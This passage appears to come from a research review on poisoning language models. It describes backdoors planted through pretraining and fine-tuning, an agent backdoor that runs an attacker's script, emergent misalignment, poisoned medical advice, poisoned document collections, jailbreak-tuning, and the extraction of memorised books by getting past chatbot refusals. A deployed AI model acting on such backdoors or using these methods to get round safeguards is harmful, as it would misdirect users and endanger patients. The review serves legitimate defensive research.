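To test whether poison could slant a model's beliefs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions about each of 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and kept ten questions from each pair for testing. The factual poison always supported the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Poisoned models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than its rival more often than clean models did, and one model with 7 billion parameters wrote that California is larger than Texas, which is false. Graf and colleagues later used web comments as poison and found that instruction tuning removed most of a similar bias. More of the effect remained in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because their poison consisted of questions and answers, much like the test.

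### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers do nothing until someone acts on them, an agent can act by itself. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poison in pretraining data could make a command-line agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, and so change the harm after the model was trained. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They turned the models into agents through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

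They compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' chats. Declarations were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

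After all the clean training, attacks using declarations and the file-path trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Demonstrations reached only 3.2% and 0.0% in the largest model. The researchers suggest that clean training can replace a pattern of response but does not correct a false "fact" that the model has absorbed. If so, Zhang and colleagues' attempt to produce harmful compliance may have failed as much because of the form of the poison as because of its aim.

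These success rates need careful reading. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every attempt has the same chance p of producing the command, then

success rate over 32 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^32

A rate of 92.7% corresponds to a chance of success per attempt (p) of about 8%, and a rate of 10.5% to about 0.35%. If some prompts are more susceptible than others, the average chance per attempt is higher than these figures, but the 92.7% rate does not mean that the agent obeyed nine times out of ten. Counting over many attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it is a poor measure of the risk to one user in one session.

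Clean fine-tuning also made this backdoor usable. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of the backdoor. Fine-tuning taught the model the format, and the attack's success rate with the file-path trigger reached 92.0% in the largest model. DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed that rate.

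The planted command was a fixed string, which a model can memorise. It would be more worrying if a poisoned coding agent wrote a different hidden flaw into each program it edited. The researchers leave open whether poisoning pretraining data could cause this.

### Poison in successive training stages

Developers take fine-tuning examples and preference ratings from different suppliers, so more than one stage of training may contain poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of poisoning, with the aim of making models comply with harmful requests. They used four open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of the refusal examples by adding a trigger phrase and replacing the refusal with a harmful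 answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero in all four models. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that uses a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The outcome changed when the researchers also poisoned the preference data by swapping the better and worse answers wherever the trigger appeared.

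In the DPO runs on the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning the refusals alone gave 0%, even at 4%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better to split a fixed amount of poison between the stages. The advantage is modest, since poisoning 2% of the preference pairs alone also gave 100%. They also measure the amount of poison by adding percentages of two datasets that differ in size, so the same total can mean different numbers of poisoned examples.

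The PPO runs are better evidence that the stages interact. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoned fine-tuning followed by clean PPO. Combining the two kinds of poisoning produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest.

Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as proof that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor. Their main experiments don't quite test that, because the second round of poisoning replaced clean training instead of following it. In the run closest to a proper test, they placed clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, and the original backdoor did not return. Poisoned later training can preserve a backdoor, but these results do not show that it can restore one after a thorough clean stage.

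Most of the experiments also assume a single attacker using one trigger throughout. In a shorter test with two attackers and two triggers, the researchers scored a Llama model's answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. In the DPO version, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the preference trigger. In the PPO version, neither trigger had much effect. Unconnected attackers may therefore do little to strengthen each other's attacks.

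### Slanted writing without a trigger phrase

Poisoned fine-tuning data can also work without a trigger, by affecting a whole kind of task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights. The poison made a model insert content chosen by the attacker whenever it did a particular kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The content was either a fixed word or name, such as "Guatemala", or anything from a category, such as countries in Central America. An attacker might use the same method to place a brand in every product description, though the PoisonForge benchmark used only years, animals, places and people's names.

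Across 16 versions of the attack on the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%. The best version exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models. The design of the poison mattered much more than model size, which made no consistent difference. Mentioning a fixed word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, raised success from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, success fell from 33.7% when the researchers asked for 100 words to 11.4% when they asked for 1,000. Attacks on two other writing tasks succeeded less often, averaging 22.0% and 12.3%. Some of the planted words, such as "birds", might appear in an ordinary poem, so the poison may not have caused every match.

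The training method made the largest difference. Most runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones alone. Average success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the poison being diluted across many more weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dilution from that of the learning rate. Souly and colleagues had found that the learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

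A dialect can also serve as a trigger. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies based on ten racist stereotypes. They mixed these pairs into an ordinary fine-tuning set and trained two small Llama models on it with LoRA. They then gave the models equivalent prompts in that dialect and in Standard American English, and used an automatic classifier to score the replies for toxicity.

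With 5% of examples poisoned, the score for the dialect rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.3 to 35.1 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The scores for standard English rose less, to 11.5 and 4.5 respectively. The harm fell mainly on speakers of the dialect, and a test in standard English would have understated it.

Abbas and colleagues also claim that small doses are enough and that larger models are more vulnerable, but their figures are too erratic to support either claim. Only two of the six poisoned versions of the 3-billion model scored worse on the dialect than the unpoisoned one. With 200 poisoned examples in a larger clean set, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4, which reverses the order at 5%. GPT-4o, used as a second measure, found stereotypes in 72% of the larger model's replies at the 5% rate. Some of the stereotyped replies had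 low toxicity scores, so a filter for offensive words would miss part of the effect.

When Abbas and colleagues asked for racist content, the original models refused, but the poisoned models complied and used slurs that appeared nowhere in the planted examples. The researchers conclude that the poison had weakened the models' safeguards in general. They do not report how often this happened, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so the poison may not have been the only cause.

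### Effects wider than the training data

Researchers who have studied this kind of spread more carefully call it emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

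In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 prompts on other matters. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects led to bad responses on other matters, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading the data, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

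The same thing happened under reinforcement learning, where the model received higher scores for giving bad answers but never saw any written by someone else. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad behaviour is easy to specify and may draw on something the model already contains.

They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential feature was active on text associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web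 documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. According to this explanation, the model learns a representation of a bad character during pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens it.

Misalignment learned from bad advice on one subject spreads unevenly to others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and more than 40% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. The rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, and lower on questions about the model's worldview or everyday relationships. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning. A general test might therefore miss the damage if its questions cover the less affected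 topics.

Mixing in ordinary data can also prevent most of the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two open models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each training set. Only one of the six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the fraction of incorrect data, and that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse it in a model trained on insecure code. Emergent misalignment therefore seems easier to dilute than a backdoor with a rare trigger, probably because ordinary chat contains many examples of good behaviour but hardly ever contains the trigger.

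In the studies of pretraining poison, successive stages, slanted writing and dialect, the researchers acted as attackers and planted a specific behaviour. Only the slurs in the dialect study went beyond what they had planted. The experiments on emergent misalignment did not simulate an attack. The researchers chose the bad training data, but the broad change in the model was a side effect, not a behaviour shown in the data. An attacker could try to use emergent misalignment on purpose, but would have little control over the result. A developer could also cause it by accident, for instance with a fine-tuning set full of bad advice. Wang and colleagues found the risk lower with natural human-written data, which caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

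### Which effects stay confined

Backdoors had the most narrowly targeted effects. Zhang and colleagues' models, trained to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, produced no more of it than clean models when the trigger was absent. The poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was removed from the attack prompts. Their scores on ordinary tests also matched those of clean models. Sun and colleagues' attack used no trigger phrase, yet the planted words appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, although one configuration reached 6.6%.

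A trigger may still cover more inputs than the ones in the poison. The agents responded to file paths they had never seen almost as often as to those in the poisoned documents (92.0% and 92.2% in the largest model after fine-tuning). All of these paths contained the same company name, so the model may have learned only that word. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found something similar with a trigger that cited a section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any citation of that form, but tests of 42 variations and related phrases showed that the backdoor was narrower. In PoisonForge, by contrast, models learned whole categories when these were regular enough. After seeing seven different years in the poison, they produced 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their output were new. With people's names, they mostly repeated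 the few they had seen.

The context in which a model learns a behaviour also affects how widely that behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this without any attacker. They fine-tuned two open models on four behaviours, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, each under 15 different standing instructions, which produced 120 models. They then tested each model under the other instructions. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under more unusual instructions tended to stay confined to those instructions. The further the instruction moved the model's internal state from its default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

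This pattern would help explain why the effects of poison tied to a strange trigger stay confined to that trigger, while the effects of bad advice given in the assistant's normal voice spread. It also suggests that confinement depends on a model's training history. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins under its default settings, and then trained the same habit under another instruction, the gap between that instruction and the others fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. An attacker who poisons pretraining data cannot control what the developer does afterwards, and so cannot be sure that a hidden behaviour will stay hidden.

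Most of these measurements of precision also count only the behaviour that the researchers planted. Sun and colleagues searched other tasks for the planted words, and the agent study searched for the planted command. Researchers found emergent misalignment by asking questions unrelated to the training data, and a search for planted behaviour could miss changes in a poisoned model's answers to such questions.

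## Experiments that set poisoning beside prompt attacks and extraction

Researchers usually study poisoning and prompt attacks separately, on different models and tasks, so their success rates are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues' test of leaked conversations is an exception, but it covered only one aim. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, using both kinds of attack on the same models and the same patient notes.

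### Two attacks on the same patient notes

The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of anonymised critical-care records and used GPT-4 to shorten them. Each model had to decide whether a patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, choose a drug, and list the diagnostic tests the patient needed. The attacks were designed to make the models discourage vaccination, add the dangerous combination of ibuprofen and warfarin to prescriptions, and order ultrasound, CT, X-ray and MRI scans regardless of need.

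In the prompt attack, every request came with a hidden instruction to do one of these things. This represents a company that builds an application on someone else's model and adds text that users never see. For the fine-tuning attack, the researchers collected the harmful answers the prompt attack had produced for 1,000 of the notes. They then trained models to give such answers to the ordinary request, without the hidden instruction. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on harmless answers to the same notes. They tested both attacks and the control on the remaining 200 notes.

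The table gives the share of test patients for whom GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Original model | With malicious prompt | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
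| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Poisoned fine-tuning and the prompt attack were about equally effective on GPT-4o, although Yang and colleagues describe the effects of poisoning as slightly weaker. The vaccine figures fit that description, but the poisoned model recommended all four scans more often than the prompted one, partly because fine-tuning on clean data also made the model recommend more scans. The prompt raised MRI recommendations by 64 percentage points and the poisoning raised them by 52, each relative to its own control. The prompt lowered vaccine recommendations by 82 points and the poisoning lowered them by 79.

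Most of the seven other models in the results table behaved similarly. The main exception was PMC-Llama 13B, a model specialised in medicine. The malicious prompt raised its use of the dangerous drug pair only from 2.5% to 11.4%, while poisoned fine-tuning raised it to 74.1%. Yang and colleagues found that this model was bad at following instructions in general, which gave it some accidental protection against malicious instructions but not against poisoned training data.

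Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on 200 patient summaries from published medical articles and saw much the same pattern, except that the prompt attack on GPT-4's vaccine advice was less successful. In the malicious prompt, they told the model to argue from the patient's current condition. This suited hospital notes, but many of the published cases also described the patient's recovery. They suggest that prompt attacks may carry over to new settings less well than fine-tuning attacks, although one task on one model is weak evidence for that.

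### Dose and exam scores

When the researchers increased the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set, harmful answers became more common in every model they tried. The effect kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound, but for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 needed a far smaller share, fewer than 100 examples even in a dataset of 100,000.

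Yang and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned data. The lack of a trigger may matter at least as much, because the clean examples answered the same kind of request in the opposite way and so counteracted the poison. Training the model to show the same medical behaviour only when a rare trigger appears would show which explanation is right, but the study did not test this.

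The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o entirely on poisoned data for one task at a time. They then tested the resulting models on three standard sets of medical exam questions and compared the scores with those of the models fine-tuned on clean data.

| Task in the fine-tuning data | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
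| Prescribing | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues treat the scores as essentially unchanged, which is fair for most of the nine comparisons. But the vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA and the prescribing model lost 6.5 on PubMedQA. Both drops are more than three times their standard error, too large to dismiss as noise. Even so, nobody would guess from a drop of this size that a model had nearly stopped recommending vaccines.

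The exams did not reveal the problem because their questions covered other topics. The poison had no trigger, so the model gave bad advice in response to ordinary requests, and a clinic that checked the model's vaccine advice on a few dozen patients would probably have noticed.

### What the comparison can support

The success rates are similar partly because the poisoned examples were outputs of the prompt attack, so the fine-tuned models learned to imitate a model under attack. This makes the two sets of results easy to compare, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with examples written specifically for poisoning.

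The attackers in this study also have far more access than an outsider who slips a few bad pages into a web crawl. One writes an application's standing instructions. The other chooses up to 100% of the data used to fine-tune a model and distributes the altered weights, which is close to publishing a doctored model. The experiment is good evidence that both routes can lead to the same harmful advice, but it can't show which route is easier for an outsider.

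The malicious prompt has to accompany every query, while the fine-tuned fault stays in the weights. This difference may be smaller in practice, because an application can automatically add the same hidden text to each request as long as nobody inspects it. Paraphrasing the request weakened both attacks on GPT-4o.

All of these models are now old (the version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024), and newer systems may respond differently to both attacks. In the study, newer models were no safer than older ones, and Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models. If following instructions well makes a model easier to attack through its prompt, as the PMC-Llama result suggests, general improvements won't necessarily make models safer.

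### Drawing something out and putting something in

The two attacks in the medical study had the same aim, which is unusual. Jailbreaks and extraction queries draw out abilities or text that a model already has, while poisoning adds a behaviour or association that it would not otherwise have learned. Prompt injection doesn't fit this division neatly, because it can add content to the output without changing the weights. In the medical study, the hidden instruction named ibuprofen and warfarin, and the model copied them into its answer; the instruction did not draw out a suppressed tendency to prescribe the two together.

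### How researchers recognise memorised text

A model's output can match a published text that the model has not memorised. The match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have supplied the words, as when a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence. Researchers therefore usually count text as memorised only if the output matches it exactly or nearly exactly for at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

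*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct check, which measures how often a model reproduces passages from its training data and how often it reproduces comparable passages that it cannot have seen. OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 1.84% of passages from after its training. At that length, about 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable writing.

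Memorisation also does not guarantee that anyone can extract the text. For a model with weights θ, a prompt p and a passage y of n tokens,

probability of y = q_θ(y₁ | p) × q_θ(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q_θ(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. For a long passage this product can be extremely small. For Llama 3.1 70B, another open model, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could count as memorised at a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. At the upper end of that range, an attacker would need around 10²¹ attempts to see the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorised text that an attacker is almost certain to obtain within a realistic number of queries.

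### Books from deployed models

Deployed chatbots have safety training and filters that are supposed to prevent them from reproducing memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and asked the model to continue. If it refused, they sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request, stopping when one worked. After that, they asked for more without supplying any further text from the book.

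They measured success with a deliberately strict formula:

share extracted = (words in matching passages at least 100 words long, in the right order) / (words in the whole book)

The passages could contain small differences, but only the words that matched exactly counted. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation queries |
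|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the 4.0% of the book recovered from it is still about 3,200 words. The table isn't a ranking of the models' safety, because each figure comes from one run and the researchers chose different settings for each model. The table's results are also not typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven in-copyright books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They had mainly picked books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the procedure failed at the first step, as it should have.

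These results are strong evidence that models deployed in 2025 contained long passages of books and that their safeguards did not reliably prevent them from reproducing those passages. In December 2025, 90 days after the researchers had warned the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The models had memorised *Harry Potter* through ordinary training, without any poisoning, and the researchers extracted the text through queries.

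### Training that makes extraction easier

Someone who can change a model's weights may be able to extract more memorized text from it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. In one experiment, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then gave them summaries of books by 32 other authors. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no match longer than 26 words.

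Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the measure behind the headline percentage invalid. The measure counts any match of five or more words, anywhere in the book, across 100 attempts at every excerpt. Together, the attempts produce about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so many short phrases could match by chance. The prompts were also detailed summaries, half as long as the original excerpts, and may have revealed some of the wording. Liu and colleagues removed phrases that appeared in the prompt and compared the books with unrelated texts to estimate the effect of chance, but Cooper argues that they still lacked the controls needed to show how many matches were false positives.

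Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests on other authors' books, matches covered 48.5% of the text on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in passages of 50 words or more, which is roughly 3% of an average book. The share was much higher for some books, and long passages covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o.

When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories instead, they found almost no long matches, whereas fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Learning to expand a summary was therefore not enough by itself to produce long matches. But a model trained on real novels may also write more like a novelist, which would produce more five-word matches without any memorisation. Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would help to distinguish memorisation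 from similarity of style.

Cooper, who also worked on the study of deployed models, accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, but disputes how much. Extraction through fine-tuning shows that changing the weights and querying the model can be two parts of one attack. It isn't poisoning, because the person who trains the model is the one who wants the text, and nobody has tampered with another developer's data.

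Poisoners can use the same combination against other people's data. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues added mislabelled copies of a record to a training set to find out whether the real record was also there. The contradictory copies made the real one stand out in the trained model's responses. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the data made this inference ten to a hundred times more effective, and the researchers adapted the method to extract private text from language models.

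In *Teach LLMs to Phish* (2024), Panda and colleagues used data poisoning to extract personal details. They added a few dozen harmless-looking sentences to a model's training data, which made it more likely to memorise private information that later appeared in a similar context. After the model had trained on users' data, they queried it for secrets such as credit-card numbers. The success rate was often above 10% and peaked at 50%.

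The attacker in these experiments did not know the secret, so the poison did not contain it. The poison made the model more likely to reveal secrets from other people's training data, and the attacker then extracted them with queries. Because the attack used both poisoning and queries, neither "inside-out" nor "outside-in" fully describes it.

### Poisoned fine-tuning that opens a model to jailbreaks

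Poisoning can also make a model easier to jailbreak. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) describe this in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, which comes from the same project as their study of model size. They call the method jailbreak-tuning because the poisoned fine-tuning data combines harmful examples with jailbreak-style wording.

With ordinary poisoned data, OpenAI's moderation systems detected and blocked the harmful behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of it. Jailbreak-tuning got past the defences on all four models and cut GPT-4o's refusal rate to as low as 3.6%. It sometimes produced refusal rates at least 40 percentage points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on otherwise identical data. Bowen and colleagues consider it far more powerful than jailbreak prompts alone.

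These 2024 tests concern an attacker who pays to fine-tune a model through the company's own service. The altered copy is separate from the model the public uses. The attack changes the weights, as poisoning does, but its immediate effect is more like that of a jailbreak because it gives one customer answers the company meant to withhold. The threat would be wider if the attacker passed the model on or built a product with it.

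An attacker can also poison the filters that developers train on collected jailbreaks, as Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026).

### Poisoned document collections

Retrieval poisoning, by contrast, does not change the model's weights. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted false documents in the collections that a model retrieves from, to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question.

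A planted document has to meet two conditions. The search component must rank it among the most relevant results, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The researchers planted five documents for each of 100 questions per dataset, in three collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. They compared their method with an injected instruction that simply told the model what to answer, and with false information written without regard to the search. The success rates with Google's PaLM 2 were:

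| Document collection | PoisonedRAG | Injected instruction | False information alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 62% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 71% | 57% |

These figures are for an attacker who could not see the collection or query the model or the search component. Five documents are about 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million, but that share is misleading because the model never reads the whole collection. By default the system retrieved five documents per question, the same number the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved documents were malicious, so the model usually received no others. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can take over the search results for a particular question, but much weaker evidence that a model would rely on a false document when it also had accurate ones.

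The averages also overstate PoisonedRAG's advantage over injected instructions. On HotpotQA, all three methods worked almost every time. On the other two datasets, PoisonedRAG did better at least partly because its documents ranked higher in the search, so the system retrieved more of them than of the other methods' documents.

### Where the contrast holds and where it fails

The inside-out and outside-in labels are most useful for deciding what to repair. Removing the hidden instruction ends the prompt attack in the medical study, and deleting the planted documents ends retrieval poisoning. But a model that had learned to discourage vaccination would need to be retrained or replaced. Extraction is harder to classify, because the query comes from outside but the memorised text is in the weights. A filter can block the query or the output, but the text stays in the weights, so a later attempt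 could still extract it.

The labels are a much less reliable guide to how long an attack lasts or how many people it harms. A hidden prompt in a popular application, or a false document in a shared collection, can affect everyone who uses the system until someone finds it, while a jailbreak-tuned model may have only one user.

The contrast fails altogether when an attack requires both altered weights and a particular input. An investigator could try to locate a fault by testing the two separately. The first test would run the suspicious input on a trusted copy of the model, and the second would run ordinary inputs on the suspect model. A malicious prompt would still cause harm in the first test, and the poisoned medical models would still give bad advice in the second. Neither test would reveal a backdoor, because the trusted copy never learned to respond to the trigger and the ordinary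 inputs don't contain it.

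## Simulated attacks on medical diagnosis and advice

In Yang and colleagues' medical comparison, the attacker chose the fine-tuning data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with much less access, who can only put false medical text on the web and hope that developers collect it. The study simulates this attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of pretraining text.

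### False articles in a pretraining set

The Pile combines 22 sources, which the researchers first sorted by how easily an outsider could add false text. In the study's supplement, they classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl (a vast archive of web pages), GitHub and YouTube subtitles. Most of the medical material comes from PubMed, a US government collection of biomedical papers, which they classed as stable. But a significant share also comes from Common Crawl, where many pages have unverified origins.

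The attack covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In each field, the researchers targeted ten concepts and left others alone for comparison. To create the poisoned data, they used a jailbreak prompt to get past OpenAI's safeguards and had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 fake articles about each targeted concept. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100.

The researchers changed their training program so that it sometimes drew text from the fake articles instead of the Pile, and they put none of the articles online. They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones from scratch, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. Fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens in the poisoned runs. One percent is 314 million tokens, but the 50,000 articles for one field contain only about 30 million. At that rate, a model poisoned with one field's articles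 would have been trained on each of them about ten times. An attacker could not count on that much repetition from pages that a crawler copies once.

In a second experiment, the researchers targeted only the topic of vaccines and poisoned much smaller shares of the training data. These models had 4 billion weights and were trained on about 105 billion tokens. The smallest share, 0.001% of tokens, was about a million tokens, or 2,000 articles, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

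The researchers tested the models by giving them the start of a sentence, such as the name of a concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and letting them continue. Human reviewers read hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models and judged whether each passage could cause harm.

Even the 0.001% poisoning rate produced a statistically significant rise in harmful passages. Futurism reports an increase of 4.8%, while a press report reposted as Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* says that just over 7% of answers were harmful at this poisoning rate. Both figures can be correct, since the first is an increase and the second is a total share. Both are modest, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain. For example, in a sample of 300 passages, a 7% rate of harmful passages has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

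The researchers attacked only the small models they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone, the medical centre where they work, describes the study as an attack on popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. For the largest version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, they estimated that a similar attack would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

That estimate assumes the attacker has to poison the same share of a larger dataset. This is reasonable here because vaccines, unlike a rare trigger, are a common subject, and the clean data contains plenty of accurate text about them. If the number of articles mattered instead, as in the 250-document experiments, 2,000 could still be enough.

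The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard sets of medical questions. Yang and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o, but the result here is weaker evidence than theirs that such tests miss poisoning. A model with 1.3 billion weights and so little training probably answers professional exam questions only slightly better than chance, so poisoning could barely lower its score.

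Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned 4-billion-weight models. They prompted one to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these steps significantly reduced harmful output. They note that their models had no training in following instructions or using supplied documents, so the first two methods might work better in a finished chatbot.

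### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The defence that did catch harmful output checks the model's answers without changing the model. It compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as triplets such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The graph in this study contained 416,302 triplets about 21,706 concepts, extracted automatically from PubMed.

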